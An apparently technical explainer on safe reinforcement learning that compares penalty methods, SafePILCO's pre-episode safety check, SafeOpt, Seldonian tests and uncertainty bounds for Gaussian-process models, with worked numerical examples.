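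Let θ be the probability that the policy takes the unsafe action. Both the expected return and the discounted risk equal 0.1·θ, so the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1 and a return of 0.01. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, and the penalised score is

score = 0.1·θ·(1 − 0.1·p)

| Penalty | Score if always safe | Score if always unsafe | Optimal θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
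| 10 | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |

With a penalty of 9, the optimal policy always fails, and its risk is ten times the budget. With a penalty of 11, it never uses the risk that the designer allowed. Only at 10 is the right policy among the optimal ones, but so is every other mixture of the two actions. A learning algorithm that maximises this score may return a policy that is far too dangerous or one that is needlessly cautious. (The calculation treats the choice as made only once. If the policy chooses again at every step, the best permitted θ falls to about 0.09, but the tie remains.)

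A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount of return for each unit of risk. In a system with finitely many states and actions, the policy that maximises this penalised return normally takes one definite action in each state. However, the best policy within a risk budget may have to choose at random between a rewarding action and a safe one. A fixed penalty allows that mixture only when the two actions score exactly the same, and even then it does not determine how often to choose each. Large systems have many policies with closely spaced levels of risk, so a well-chosen penalty may still produce a policy whose risk is close to the budget.

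This result may seem to contradict *strong duality*, a property that constrained Markov decision processes are known to have. Strong duality means that at the right penalty, the best penalised score equals the best return within the budget, once the score includes a credit for the budget itself. The example satisfies it. A penalty of 10 that arrives one step late is worth 1 per unit of discounted risk, so the score with the credit is

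0.1·θ − 1·(0.1·θ − 0.01) = 0.01

This equals the best permitted return for every θ. Strong duality guarantees that the two optimal values are equal and that at least one policy is optimal for both problems, but other policies with the best penalised score may exceed the budget.

A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight after each round, would not necessarily settle in this example either. The best policy always fails when the weight is below the critical value, so the weight rises, and never fails when the weight is above it, so the weight falls. The average risk over many rounds can meet the budget even if no single policy does.

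Random disturbances can also leave every policy with some risk. This happens in Polymenakos and colleagues' Gaussian model of the junction, so the theorem has no safe policy to select and does not provide a penalty that enforces their 10% risk limit. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm optimality in such cases and recommend a bounded-risk constraint instead.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random systems in an appendix. They call an action irrecoverable if its lowest achievable probability of failure is at least p (here p is a probability, not a penalty). They assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their threshold for the penalty has q·γ^H − p in its denominator, which must be positive for the derivation to work. But they note that q cannot exceed p, so the denominator is never positive. With rewards between 0 and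 1, no penalty satisfies their inequality.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid a risk budget by asking for the lowest achievable probability of failure, whatever the task rewards. For tasks without discounting, they propose a penalty of about

(R_max − R_min)·D / C

D is the longest expected time until the episode ends. C, the *controllability*, is the smallest difference between any two policies in the probability of ending safely. If rewards span 1 unit and D is 50, the penalty is 50 when C is 1 and 500 when C is 0.1. Taken literally, this definition makes C zero and the penalty infinite whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the formula needs to exclude such pairs. The penalty also serves a different purpose from a budget, because the resulting policy gives up any amount of return for the slightest reduction in risk.

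### Penalising only the excess

A penalty can meet a risk budget if it applies only to expected cost above the budget. This is how Zhang and colleagues construct their learning algorithm, P3O. In the two-action example, with κ as the penalty weight, the objective becomes

0.1·θ − κ·max(0, 0.1·θ − 0.01)

With κ = 2, the score rises from 0 to 0.01 as θ goes from 0 to 0.1, then falls to −0.08 at θ = 1. The only optimum is therefore θ = 0.1, the best permitted policy. Optimisation theorists call this an *exact penalty*, because a finite weight gives exactly the solution of the constrained problem.

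Zhang and colleagues argue that a weight is large enough if it at least equals the largest Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum, which is 1 here. But when the weight κ is 1, every θ from 0.1 to 1 scores 0.01, and every θ above 0.1 exceeds the budget. The last step of their proof treats an inequality as a contradiction even though the two sides can be equal. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) correct this with a short proof in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, which requires the weight to exceed the multiplier. Their proof assumes a convex problem, but problems with neural-network policies are generally not convex.

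The penalty needs its sharp corner at the budget. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as quadratic ones, typically become exact only as the weight goes to infinity. If the penalty in the example squares the excess instead, a weight of 10 gives a risk of 0.06, six times the budget, and a weight of 1,000 still gives 0.0105.

A penalty on the excess is harder to apply than one on individual violations. The excess depends on the average cost over many episodes, so the algorithm cannot simply subtract the penalty from the reward at each step. It has to estimate both the excess and how the excess changes with the policy. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) notes that this estimation introduces bias with both exact and quadratic penalties. Suppose a policy's true average cost equals its budget of 5, but the average measured over a batch of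 episodes is equally likely to be 3 or 7. If negative values are set to zero, the measured excess is either 0 or 2, so it averages 1 even though the true excess is 0.

The multiplier is also unknown before training, and a very large penalty weight κ is not a safe substitute. Like CPO, P3O evaluates a new policy on states that the previous policy visited, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from this grows in proportion to κ. They either increase κ gradually up to a cap or rescale the learning signals so that one fixed value suits different tasks.

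Milosevic and colleagues used a penalty weight of 30 in a related algorithm that lets each update use only 5% of the remaining budget. They tested it on eight simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25. The final average cost was within the budget on six tasks, but was 37.9 and 53.4 on the other two. Although the penalty is exact in theory, training did not always find a policy within the budget.

### What the theorem leaves out

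To calculate p*, a designer needs the longest time to failure, the lowest value of any safe state and the rewards available outside the kernel. A designer who knew all this would already know most of what the learner has to discover. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is often impossible to compute and offer the formula mainly as a guide to what raises or lowers it.

The model may have no maximum time to failure. A pendulum that starts just past its balance point takes longer to fall the closer it starts to that point, with no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues discuss a standard model of walking robots that also predicts falls taking infinitely many steps. They argue that real falls do not take this long and that the model is inaccurate at the edge of the kernel. That is plausible for walking, but the designer still has to choose T from experience.

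The theorem also assumes exact values, but neural networks approximate them, and an error in one state's value can spread to neighbouring states across the kernel's edge. A large penalty makes such errors more serious. In the 50-step problem with a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10, so a 0.5% error in a value near −2,150 is larger than the whole range of returns. In the satellite example with negative rewards, the cut-off between safe and unsafe options had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety once a learner approximates the values.

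Some popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus for randomness to the penalised return, which keeps the probability of every action above zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty can then rule out unsafe actions entirely. If a state offers one safe action and one unsafe action worth 5 units less, and the bonus has a weight of 1, the policy takes the unsafe action 0.67% of the time. Over 1,000 such choices, it will almost certainly take the unsafe action at least once. A finite penalty can still make the safe action the most likely one everywhere, so a designer can remove the randomness after training by keeping only the most likely actions, although the random policy still runs during training. The paper's experiments also suggest that the bonus makes policies keep a greater distance from the limits.

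Very large penalties also slow learning. Thomas and colleagues tested several fixed costs in simulation and found that higher ones substantially reduced violations but slowed the growth in reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a small grid world with a lava square, where small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed convergence. A designer therefore wants a penalty only moderately above the threshold, even though the theorem sets no upper limit.

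Finally, the theorem does not limit violations during training. If training succeeds, a sufficient penalty gives what Milosevic and colleagues call *safe convergence*, a final policy that meets the constraints, but not *safe exploration*, which requires every policy during training to meet them. A learner without a model of the system has to experience failures before the penalty can affect its behaviour. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm also learns the size of the penalty this way. It uses the gap between the highest and lowest values estimated so far, and in a random environment the penalty slowly increases each time the system enters an unsafe state.

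## How can an unsafe episode be blocked before it starts?

A learner with a model of its system can use the model to predict failures before any occur on the machine. Polymenakos and colleagues built such a method on PILCO, the algorithm that trained the block-stacking arm. They first called it SafePen, then released it as software in 2020 under the name SafePILCO.

SafePILCO also uses a penalty. Predicted danger lowers a policy's score during the search, and the safety check then blocks the resulting policy if it is still too risky. The experiments therefore compare a penalty alone with a penalty plus the safety check. Polymenakos and colleagues did not test the check alone. It would be unlikely to work in this design because, without the penalty, the search would tend to produce the same unsafe policy after every block.

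### Learning a model from random actions

Polymenakos and colleagues collected their first data by letting the controller act at random, for one episode at the junction and ten with the swimming robot. No safety check covers these episodes because there is no model yet, and the violation counts reported for the swimmer exclude them.

SafePILCO then fits a Gaussian process to the data. Each data point links a state and an action to the change in the state over the next time step. For example, if the car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes as hard as it can for half a second, its position changes by 4.75 m and its velocity by −1 m/s. The model assumes that similar states and actions lead to similar changes. Far from any data, it predicts no change on average, but with high uncertainty.

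### Predicting a whole episode

The model predicts one step at a time, so SafePILCO chains the predictions together. It describes the state at each step by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a variance Σ (a matrix if there are several state variables). To get from one step to the next, it works out which actions the policy would choose across that distribution, uses the Gaussian process to predict the resulting change, and adds the change to the state. For a single state variable:

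μ(t) = μ(t−1) + μ_change

Σ(t) = Σ(t−1) + Σ_change + 2·cov(state, change)

The covariance term accounts for feedback. Suppose the car's position has a standard deviation of 1 m and its change over the next step has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance grows from 1 to 1.25. But a policy that brakes harder when the car is further ahead makes the change smaller when the position is larger. With a covariance of −0.2, the variance falls to 1 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.85, so a good controller can make the car's next position less uncertain than its current one.

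An uncertain input to a Gaussian process does not produce a Gaussian output. The output distribution may be lopsided or have two peaks, for instance if the car might cross either before or after the other one. SafePILCO replaces this distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This approximation, known as *moment matching*, makes the next step possible to calculate but can lead to a wrong estimate of the risk.

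### One probability for the episode

For each step, SafePILCO calculates the probability q(t) that the state lies in the safe set, which is the share of the predicted Gaussian inside S. The calculation requires a safe set built from upper and lower limits on individual state variables, joined by AND or OR. At the junction, q(t) is 1 minus the probability that both cars are within 10 m of the centre. Multiplying the values for all T steps gives the estimated probability that the whole episode is safe:

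Q = q(1) · q(2) · … · q(T)

Suppose that the controlled car waits 14 m short of the centre while the other car crosses, and that its position is uncertain by 2 m. The edge of the junction zone is two standard deviations away, so the car has a 2.3% chance of being over the line. If the other car spends four steps in the zone, Q is 0.977⁴, or 0.91, and the episode runs. If it spends five, Q is 0.89 and the safety check blocks the episode. (The product treats the steps as independent, which overstates the risk here, because a stationary car that is behind the line at one step is still behind it at the next.)

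Because the probabilities multiply, each step must be much safer than the episode as a whole. With a 10% risk limit and 25 steps, the average step must be safe with probability 0.9^(1/25), or about 99.58%. At 99% per step, Q would be 0.78 and the episode would not run. The table shows the same calculation for three of the tasks, including one where the controller heats two rooms from a shared air supply for 12 hours.

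| Task | Steps per episode | Risk limit | Safe probability needed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot | 25 | 10% | 99.58% |
| Junction | 50 | 10% | 99.79% |
| Two-room heating | 48 | 5% | 99.89% |

The risk does not have to be spread evenly across the steps. The swimmer could take a 9% risk at one step if the other 24 were almost certainly safe.

The original papers use ε for both the lowest acceptable Q and the greatest tolerated risk. Copying the tolerated risk of 0.10 from their lists of settings into the algorithm's test, Q > ε, would allow policies with a predicted violation risk of 89%.

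### Raising the penalty until a policy passes

SafePILCO searches for the policy with the highest value of

J = R + ξ·Q

where R is the predicted return and ξ is the penalty weight. (Strictly, ξ·Q is a reward for safety, but losing it has the same effect as a penalty.) The model also provides the exact gradient of J, which shows how J would change with a small adjustment to each policy parameter. A standard optimiser follows this gradient until J stops improving or a limit on computation runs out. The safety check then handles the resulting policy as follows:

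- If Q is below 1 minus the risk limit, the episode does not run. SafePILCO multiplies ξ by a constant greater than 1 and optimises again.
- If Q is high enough, the policy runs on the system, and SafePILCO refits the model with the new data.
- If Q is well above the required level, SafePILCO also lowers ξ, so the next search puts more weight on return.

The loop ends when the system performs the task or the allowance of episodes runs out.

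Suppose the search can choose between only two policies. The fast one has a predicted return of 20 and a Q of 0.6, and the cautious one has a predicted return of 15 and a Q of 0.95. The weight starts at 5 and doubles after each block.

| ξ | J of the fast policy | J of the cautious policy | Proposed policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.0 | 19.75 | Fast | Blocked |
| 10 | 26.0 | 24.5 | Fast | Blocked |
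| 20 | 32.0 | 34.0 | Cautious | Runs |

With only a penalty at a fixed weight of 5, the system would have run the fast policy despite its 40% predicted risk. SafePILCO reaches the cautious policy after two blocked episodes, which use computing time but cause no wear on the machine. The Lagrangian method also raises its weight when the danger is too high, but it has to measure the excess in episodes the system has already run.

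The veto also makes the exact weight less important. In the two-action example, a fixed penalty had to equal one critical value, and even then it did not select the right policy. In SafePILCO, too low a weight leads to a blocked episode instead of a violation. Too high a weight still makes the policy more cautious than the risk limit requires, and SafePILCO lowers it only in steps, as policies pass the safety check by a wide margin. Polymenakos and colleagues recommend starting with a fairly high weight. The early policies are then cautious enough to run, their data improve the model, and return gradually matters more as the weight falls.

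The check guarantees only that every policy the learner proposes and runs has passed it according to the model at that time. Polymenakos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can certify perfect compliance for an initially unknown system from data without further assumptions.

### When no policy passes

A blocked episode yields no new data, so the algorithm proposes the next policy using the same Gaussian process model and a larger ξ. Increasing ξ helps if the blocked policy is dangerous and the algorithm can use the model to find a safer one. It may not help if Q is low because the model is uncertain.

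Suppose a policy stops the car 16 m from the centre, 6 m short of the zone. If the model's uncertainty about the position is 5 m, the car has an 11.5% chance of being in the zone, and Q is 0.61 over the four steps in which the other car crosses. If the uncertainty is 2 m, the chance is 0.13% and Q is 0.995. More data might therefore be enough for the same policy to pass, but the learner cannot collect that data until some policy passes. If it finds no policy that is safe enough under the current model, learning stops in a *deadlock*.

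Polymenakos and colleagues plot the value of Q for successive proposals in two training runs at the junction. In one, the safety check blocked the first five proposals and passed the later ones. In the other, Q was still below 0.9 after 20 blocked proposals. They report that in 1 of 48 runs, SafePILCO never ran a policy on the system. This may be the second plotted run, since they refer to the plot when they mention it. They describe such behaviour as uncommon but possible, and point out that no collision can occur while the check is blocking proposals.

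Even so, the designer still has no controller. SafePILCO has no backup policy and no rule for collecting data more safely. The designer can run more random episodes at the start, and the 2020 software used five instead of one for its version of the junction task. However, those episodes run without a check, so this avoids deadlock by accepting more risk.

Another possible cause is poor initialisation. Polymenakos and colleagues warn that a badly initialised controller may take no action, or nearly the same action everywhere. The gradient is then close to zero, so it gives little indication of which way to adjust the policy. Raising ξ does not solve this, because it only multiplies a value that is close to zero. They suggest rescaling the data, which often helps.

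### Four ways to reward safety

Q has two separate jobs in SafePILCO. It decides whether a policy may run, and it guides the search for the next one. Only the first job requires the actual probability, so Polymenakos and colleagues tested whether another measure of safety would guide the search better. The safety check used Q throughout. They compared four terms in the objective:

- **Probability:** Q itself.
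- **Bell-shaped penalties:** the smooth penalties that Deisenroth and colleagues placed around the blocks.
- **Logarithm:** log Q, which equals the sum of log q(t) over all steps.
- **Sum:** q(1) + q(2) + … + q(T).

There is a good reason to look for alternatives. The gradient of Q is

dQ/dθ = Σ [ dq(t)/dθ · (product of q at all the other steps) ]

where θ stands for the policy parameters. If four steps each have a safe probability of only 0.1, the product for each of those steps is at most 0.1³. An adjustment that makes one of them safer therefore changes Q by at most a thousandth of the improvement. The worse the policy is, the weaker the signal to improve it. The logarithm and the sum avoid this, because their gradients have no such products.

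Each term was tested in 32 runs at the junction, with at most 15 executed episodes per run after the initial data. A lower cost means better task performance. A run is unsolved if the algorithm failed to propose a controller.

| Safety term | Unsolved runs | Executed episodes | Collisions | Collisions per 100 executed episodes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 327 | 12 | 3.7 | 8.75 |
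| Bell-shaped penalties | 0 | 412 | 8 | 1.9 | 9.19 |
| Logarithm | 4 | 166 | 4 | 2.4 | 8.78 |
| Sum | 6 | 315 | 11 | 3.5 | 9.28 |

The logarithm and the sum should have given a stronger signal, but only they left runs unsolved. If the probability and the logarithm were equally prone to failure, all four failures would occur with the logarithm about 6% of the time. The same calculation for the sum's six failures gives about 1%, so the sum's disadvantage is less likely to be luck.

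Polymenakos and colleagues conclude only that the logarithm and the sum made the optimisation harder. The sum may have done so partly because it can rank a less safe policy above a safer one. Over 50 steps, a policy that is certain to collide at one step and safe at the other 49 scores 49. A policy with a 97.5% chance of being safe at each step scores 48.75, although it has a 28% chance of finishing the episode safely and the first has none. Giving the sum a higher weight would not correct this ranking. The logarithm does not have this problem, since it ranks policies in the same order as Q.

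The logarithm had the fewest collisions, four, but only about half as many episodes were executed with it as with the probability. Its collision rate was slightly higher than that of the bell-shaped penalties, though all four rates were well below the 10% limit. Polymenakos and colleagues chose the plain probability as their default because it performed well and matched the quantity in the check. However, they label their later results for the heating and swimming tasks "Add", which appears to mean the sum.

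### A deliberately cautious simulator

A safety check can use a physics simulator instead of a model learned from the machine. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues used one to check policies for a tracked rescue robot that had to drive over a wooden pallet by tilting its front and rear flippers. A policy counted as unsafe if the robot toppled, hit the ground or the obstacle hard, or struck something with a delicate part such as a sensor.

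They require the simulator to be *cautious*, meaning that it may reject a safe policy but must never pass a dangerous one. When an influential quantity is uncertain, such as the friction between track and ground, they propose simulating several possible values and using the worst outcome as the result.

The learner kept a probability distribution over the six numbers that defined a policy. It first improved this distribution in the simulator for 10 to 30 rounds of about 150 episodes each. It aimed for high reward, subject to the constraint that policies drawn from the distribution be safe at least 80% of the time on average. The learner applied this constraint through a Lagrange multiplier, which worked much like a penalty, and the distribution usually fell short of 80%.

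In the final stage, the learner drew individual policies and tested each in the simulator before any could reach the robot. It discarded those that failed and kept drawing until ten had passed. The penalty and the veto therefore had separate tasks, as in SafePILCO. A poor distribution increased the number of simulated attempts without causing more unsafe episodes on the robot.

Deadlock is less likely with this arrangement, because each draw produces a different policy and the simulator can be used to check it without data from the robot. However, Pecka and colleagues note that the simulator is hard to update with new data. The robot's experience corrected the estimated rewards but not the safety verdicts. Errors in the simulator therefore persist, whether they cause safe policies to be rejected or the same danger to be missed in every policy. Pecka and colleagues estimated the simulator's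 masses and friction coefficients by hand, so how cautious it is depends on engineering judgement rather than a proof.

### Checking controller settings directly

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, did without a model of the machine's motion. They extended *SafeOpt*, an algorithm that learns directly how safety depends on the controller's settings. After each episode, the designer's safety function g turns the recording into a number, for example the smallest distance to an obstacle. Zero or more counts as safe. A Gaussian process then predicts g for settings that the machine has not yet tried, and a new setting a may run only if

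μ(a) − k·σ(a) ≥ 0

Here μ(a) is the predicted value of g, σ(a) is its uncertainty and k is a safety margin. The condition requires even a pessimistic estimate to be safe.

SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the designer already knows to be safe and gradually expands the set of permitted settings. The theoretical version also uses a limit on how fast g can change. If the pessimistic estimate of g at the starting setting is 0.3, and g changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, then all settings within 0.15 of the start are safe. If the controller then runs at the edge of this range and the pessimistic estimate there is 0.2, the range extends by another 0.1. The expansion stops where g gets close to zero, so SafeOpt will not reach a better region that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe settings.

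This design deals with deadlock more directly than SafePILCO does, because the starting setting always remains available and the algorithm always has something to run. To make each episode informative, the algorithm looks at the permitted settings that might be the best or might enlarge the permitted set, and runs the one with the most uncertain outcome. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, a 2026 paper on a related method, reports that a single safe setting was enough to start tuning a real pendulum.

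SafeOpt's guarantee is also stronger in form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that it ever runs is safe. SafePILCO's risk limit covers one episode at a time, so the risk adds up over a training run. To achieve the stronger guarantee, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the margin

k = B + 4σ_noise·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

B limits how irregular the safety function can be, σ_noise is the scale of the measurement noise, and γ (not a discount factor here) measures how much the episodes so far could have revealed about that function. With B = 1, σ_noise = 0.5, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 8.5 standard deviations.

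In experiments with a small drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a margin of 2 instead. They explain that a constant margin roughly limits the risk in each episode, but not over the whole series. If the model is right, a setting that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. For 30 such settings with independent errors, the chance that at least one is unsafe would be 50%. Most settings do not lie exactly on the edge, so the actual risk should be lower.

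Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that most practical applications make this compromise, using a fixed margin such as 2 or 3. They note that such shortcuts often invalidate the theoretical guarantee, although the resulting behaviour may still be usefully cautious. They also cite a team that had safety violations because its Gaussian process settings were wrong. Another common assumption is that extreme measurement errors are very rare. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) present a version that also handles frequent extreme errors. They tested it on a simulated robot arm.

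Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the Gaussian process settings before the first episode, including how quickly safety can change as the controller's parameters change. They warn that if an algorithm fits these settings to data it chose itself, the true function may lie outside the predicted range. SafePILCO refits its model's settings after every executed episode, so the same kind of guarantee does not apply to it.

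Defining g is another source of error. When Berkenkamp and colleagues defined safety only as following the target position closely enough, the algorithm moved towards aggressive settings and the drone crashed. They then added a limit on how fast it could rotate, and the algorithm stopped expanding before reaching those settings. SafePILCO requires the designer to define forbidden states, which may be easier when the danger is tied to a location, as it is at the junction.

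Modelling the settings directly is restricted mainly by how many settings there are. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two at a time and describe their algorithm as mostly suited to problems with few settings. By comparison, SafePILCO's controller for the junction is a small network with at least 20 units, each with several settings of its own. Polymenakos and colleagues likewise say that modelling the settings directly calls for a simple controller but doesn't limit how complex the machine's dynamics can be.

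### Testing a policy on separate data

SafePILCO uses the same model to find a policy and to check that it is safe. If the model overrates the safety of some policies, the search is likely to choose them, because it favours policies with high predicted safety. The check then repeats the error because it relies on the same model. Testing the policy on separate data avoids this.

The simplest test of this kind is to run the finished policy through n independent test episodes and check for violations. If the true risk of a violation in each episode were above ε, the chance of seeing none would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 10% therefore takes 29 safe episodes in a row, and showing that it is at most 1% takes 299. *SMC-ES* (2026) describes a method that aims for a guarantee in this form, that with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability that the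 policy violates a safety constraint or earns less than a stated minimum reward is at most ε.

A simulator can easily provide hundreds of test episodes, but the result applies only to the simulator. Running 29 test episodes on the real car would expose it to the policy whose safety is in doubt.

*Seldonian* algorithms instead test a policy on data that already exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, sets out the procedure:

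1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour, one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The data are split because the candidate was chosen for doing well on the first part, so testing it there would give too favourable an estimate. For a physical controller, the recorded episodes come from an older policy, and the test must use them to estimate how the new one would behave. This is hard if the new policy often takes actions that the old one rarely took.

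"No Solution Found" plays the same role as a blocked episode, but *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) treats it as a legitimate result, because there may be too little data for any algorithm to show that a candidate meets the limit. The paper recommends the approach mainly where an existing solution, such as a heating system's old thermostat, can stay in use. Running the existing solution also provides more data, which SafePILCO cannot collect in a deadlock.

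The same paper points out that an algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would technically qualify as Seldonian, because the guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy but does not require it to find a safe one.

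## How reliable is the check made before an episode?

SafePILCO uses Q, the predicted probability that the system stays in the safe set throughout an episode, to decide whether to run that episode. Q can be wrong for three reasons. The learned model may not match the real system. Even if it does, the software may carry the model's uncertainty forward incorrectly from one step to the next. The software also multiplies the probabilities for the individual steps as if they were independent. This assumption does the least harm, and its effect is easy to work out.

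### Multiplying the steps

An episode with the swimming robot has 25 steps, and under a 10% risk limit each step must be safe with a probability of about 99.58%. Suppose one random draw, such as the robot's starting position, decides whether all 25 steps are safe or all 25 are violations. The whole episode is then as safe as a single step, at about 99.6%. But the check multiplies the 25 step probabilities, which gives 0.9958²⁵, or 90%, so it reports a risk of 10% when the true risk is 0.4%.

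The product can also overstate safety, but only slightly. The error is largest when no episode contains more than one violating step. The risks of the 25 steps then add up to 10.5%, while the check reports 10%. So if the probabilities for the individual steps are right, multiplying them may let through a policy just over the limit, or block one whose risk is less than a twentieth of the limit.

### Carrying uncertainty forward

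The probabilities for the individual steps are less trustworthy. They come from moment matching, SafePILCO's Gaussian approximation of the predicted state at each step. In a follow-up to their work on the safety check, Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, show that this can understate the uncertainty, so that unsafe controllers pass. Their counterexample has one state variable and no controller:

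next x = sign(x)·x⁴ if |x| < 1, and x otherwise

A trajectory that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.66, then 0.19, then 0.001. One that starts at 1.2 stays there. If the starting point has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6, about 20% of trajectories start outside ±1 and never move, while the rest move towards zero. The table shows the result of applying moment matching to this equation.

| Step | Variance from moment matching | Predicted share outside ±1 | True share outside ±1 |
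|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 13% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 6% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.6% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 20% |

Each new Gaussian places some of the stuck trajectories back inside ±1, where the next step shrinks them. If the region outside ±1 became forbidden only at step 4, much as the junction becomes dangerous only when the other car arrives, the check would estimate the risk as almost zero.

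Polymenakos and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained a Gaussian process on data from this system and drew 100 trajectories from the model. It got worse as the starting variance increased. At a variance of 0.1, hardly any trajectories started outside ±1, and moment matching caused little error. In another example, where the state stayed Gaussian, moment matching was almost exact.

Moment matching can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose a policy is equally likely to leave the car 15 m short of the junction or 15 m past it when the other car crosses. Both outcomes are safe, but the matching Gaussian is centred on the junction with a standard deviation of 15 m, which gives the car about a 50% chance of being in the zone.

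How close predictions come to a Gaussian depends on the task. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, relies on moment matching and tests whether the predictions are Gaussian, using 5,000 samples per step. For a pole balanced on a cart, 19 of the 22 steps listed passed the tests for normality. For steering around an obstacle, 13 of 21 steps failed, including every step from the twelfth onwards. These failures do not prove that the risk estimates were badly wrong, because tests with so many samples detect even small departures from a Gaussian, and the measured skewness was slight.

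Another problem with chaining predictions is that an error in the model tends to repeat, because the same unknown function governs the system at every step. The usual uncertainty calculation ignores this. Suppose the model's error in the distance travelled per step has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Over 25 steps, the total error would have a standard deviation of 2.5 m if the errors were independent, because they would partly cancel, but 12.5 m if the same error repeated at every step. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, warn that neglecting such correlations can severely degrade the uncertainty estimate. Training a separate model for each number of steps ahead avoids chaining, but these models become more complex and need more computation as the horizon grows.

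### A bound that does not need a Gaussian

Polymenakos and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a tube around the predicted trajectory. Let e(t) be the distance between the actual and predicted states at step t, and K(t) the radius of the tube. Then

Pr[e(t+1) > K(t+1)] ≤ Pr[escape]·Pr[e(t) ≤ K(t)] + Pr[e(t) > K(t)]

"Escape" means that the model takes at least one state inside the tube at step t to a point outside it at step t + 1. A trajectory is outside the tube at the next step if it was already outside or has just escaped. If the chance of being outside is 4% and the chance of an escape is 1%, the chance of being outside at the next step is at most 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.96, or 4.96%. The calculation uses the worst state anywhere in the tube, so the shape of the distribution inside does not matter.

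The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the first state. At each step, it picks the smallest radius that keeps the limit below a tolerance, such as 10%. A policy passes if the tube stays inside the safe set. Polymenakos and colleagues state the guarantee for each step separately, but a risk limit applies to a whole episode. Adding the escape probabilities also gives an upper limit on the chance that the trajectory ever leaves the tube, which is 5% instead of 4.96% in the example.

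They tested the bound on the mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must first roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. They trained the model on 500 random actions and calculated 90% bounds for a fixed sequence of five further actions. Of 1,000 trajectories drawn from the simulated car itself, 91.6% stayed within the bounds.

However, the bounds grew quickly. Over the five actions, the radius rose from 0.020 to 0.225 for position and from 0.020 to 0.595 for velocity. The predicted velocities ranged only from −0.49 to 0.53, so by the end the bound included velocities in both directions. An episode with the swimming robot has 25 steps, five times as many.

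Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a feedback controller can correct errors as they arise, so Polymenakos and colleagues also tested five small systems with one to three state variables, using 300 data points for each and predicting five steps ahead. For a system with one variable, the radius grew from 0.165 to 0.186 without control and shrank to 0.163 with a stabilising controller. For a two-variable system with a controller trained by PILCO, it shrank from 0.165 to 0.005 for one variable and 0.134 for the other. The real trajectories broke the bounds in 3.5% to 9.6% of time steps, within the 10% tolerance. The share of trajectories that broke them at least once may be higher.

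Polymenakos and colleagues recommend using this bound for SafePILCO's safety check but leave the integration to future work, so they don't report how many more episodes it would block, though it would almost certainly block more. For example, one car waits 14 m short of the junction, 4 m from the edge of the zone, with a position uncertainty of 2 m. It passes the current check with a Q of 0.91, but would pass the new one only if the tube's radius were less than 4 m. If the radius were 5 m, the algorithm would have to find a policy that waits further back, and learning would stop if it found none.

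The calculation may also become too slow for systems with many state variables, because the time needed to refine the bound grows exponentially with their number in the worst case. The tested systems had at most three state variables, while the swimming robot has eight.

### When the model itself is wrong

The tube contains the learned model's trajectories, which may differ from the machine's. Polymenakos and colleagues assume that the real system is a draw from the trained Gaussian process, and they explicitly exclude any mismatch between them. Suppose a car has collected all its data on dry roads and the state does not record whether the road is wet. On the first wet day, the model will confidently predict the wrong braking distances, and a better method of propagating its uncertainty would not correct them.

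Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, include model error in the bound. They draw many possible dynamics functions from the Gaussian process, simulate the system with each and put a margin around every resulting trajectory. With enough draws, at least one function is close to the true one everywhere, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If a single draw has a probability p of being close enough, the number needed is

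N = ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this gives 299 draws when p = 0.01 and about three million when p is one in a million. Each draw fixes the dynamics for the whole simulation, so an error repeats from step to step as it would in reality. The guarantee covers all steps jointly.

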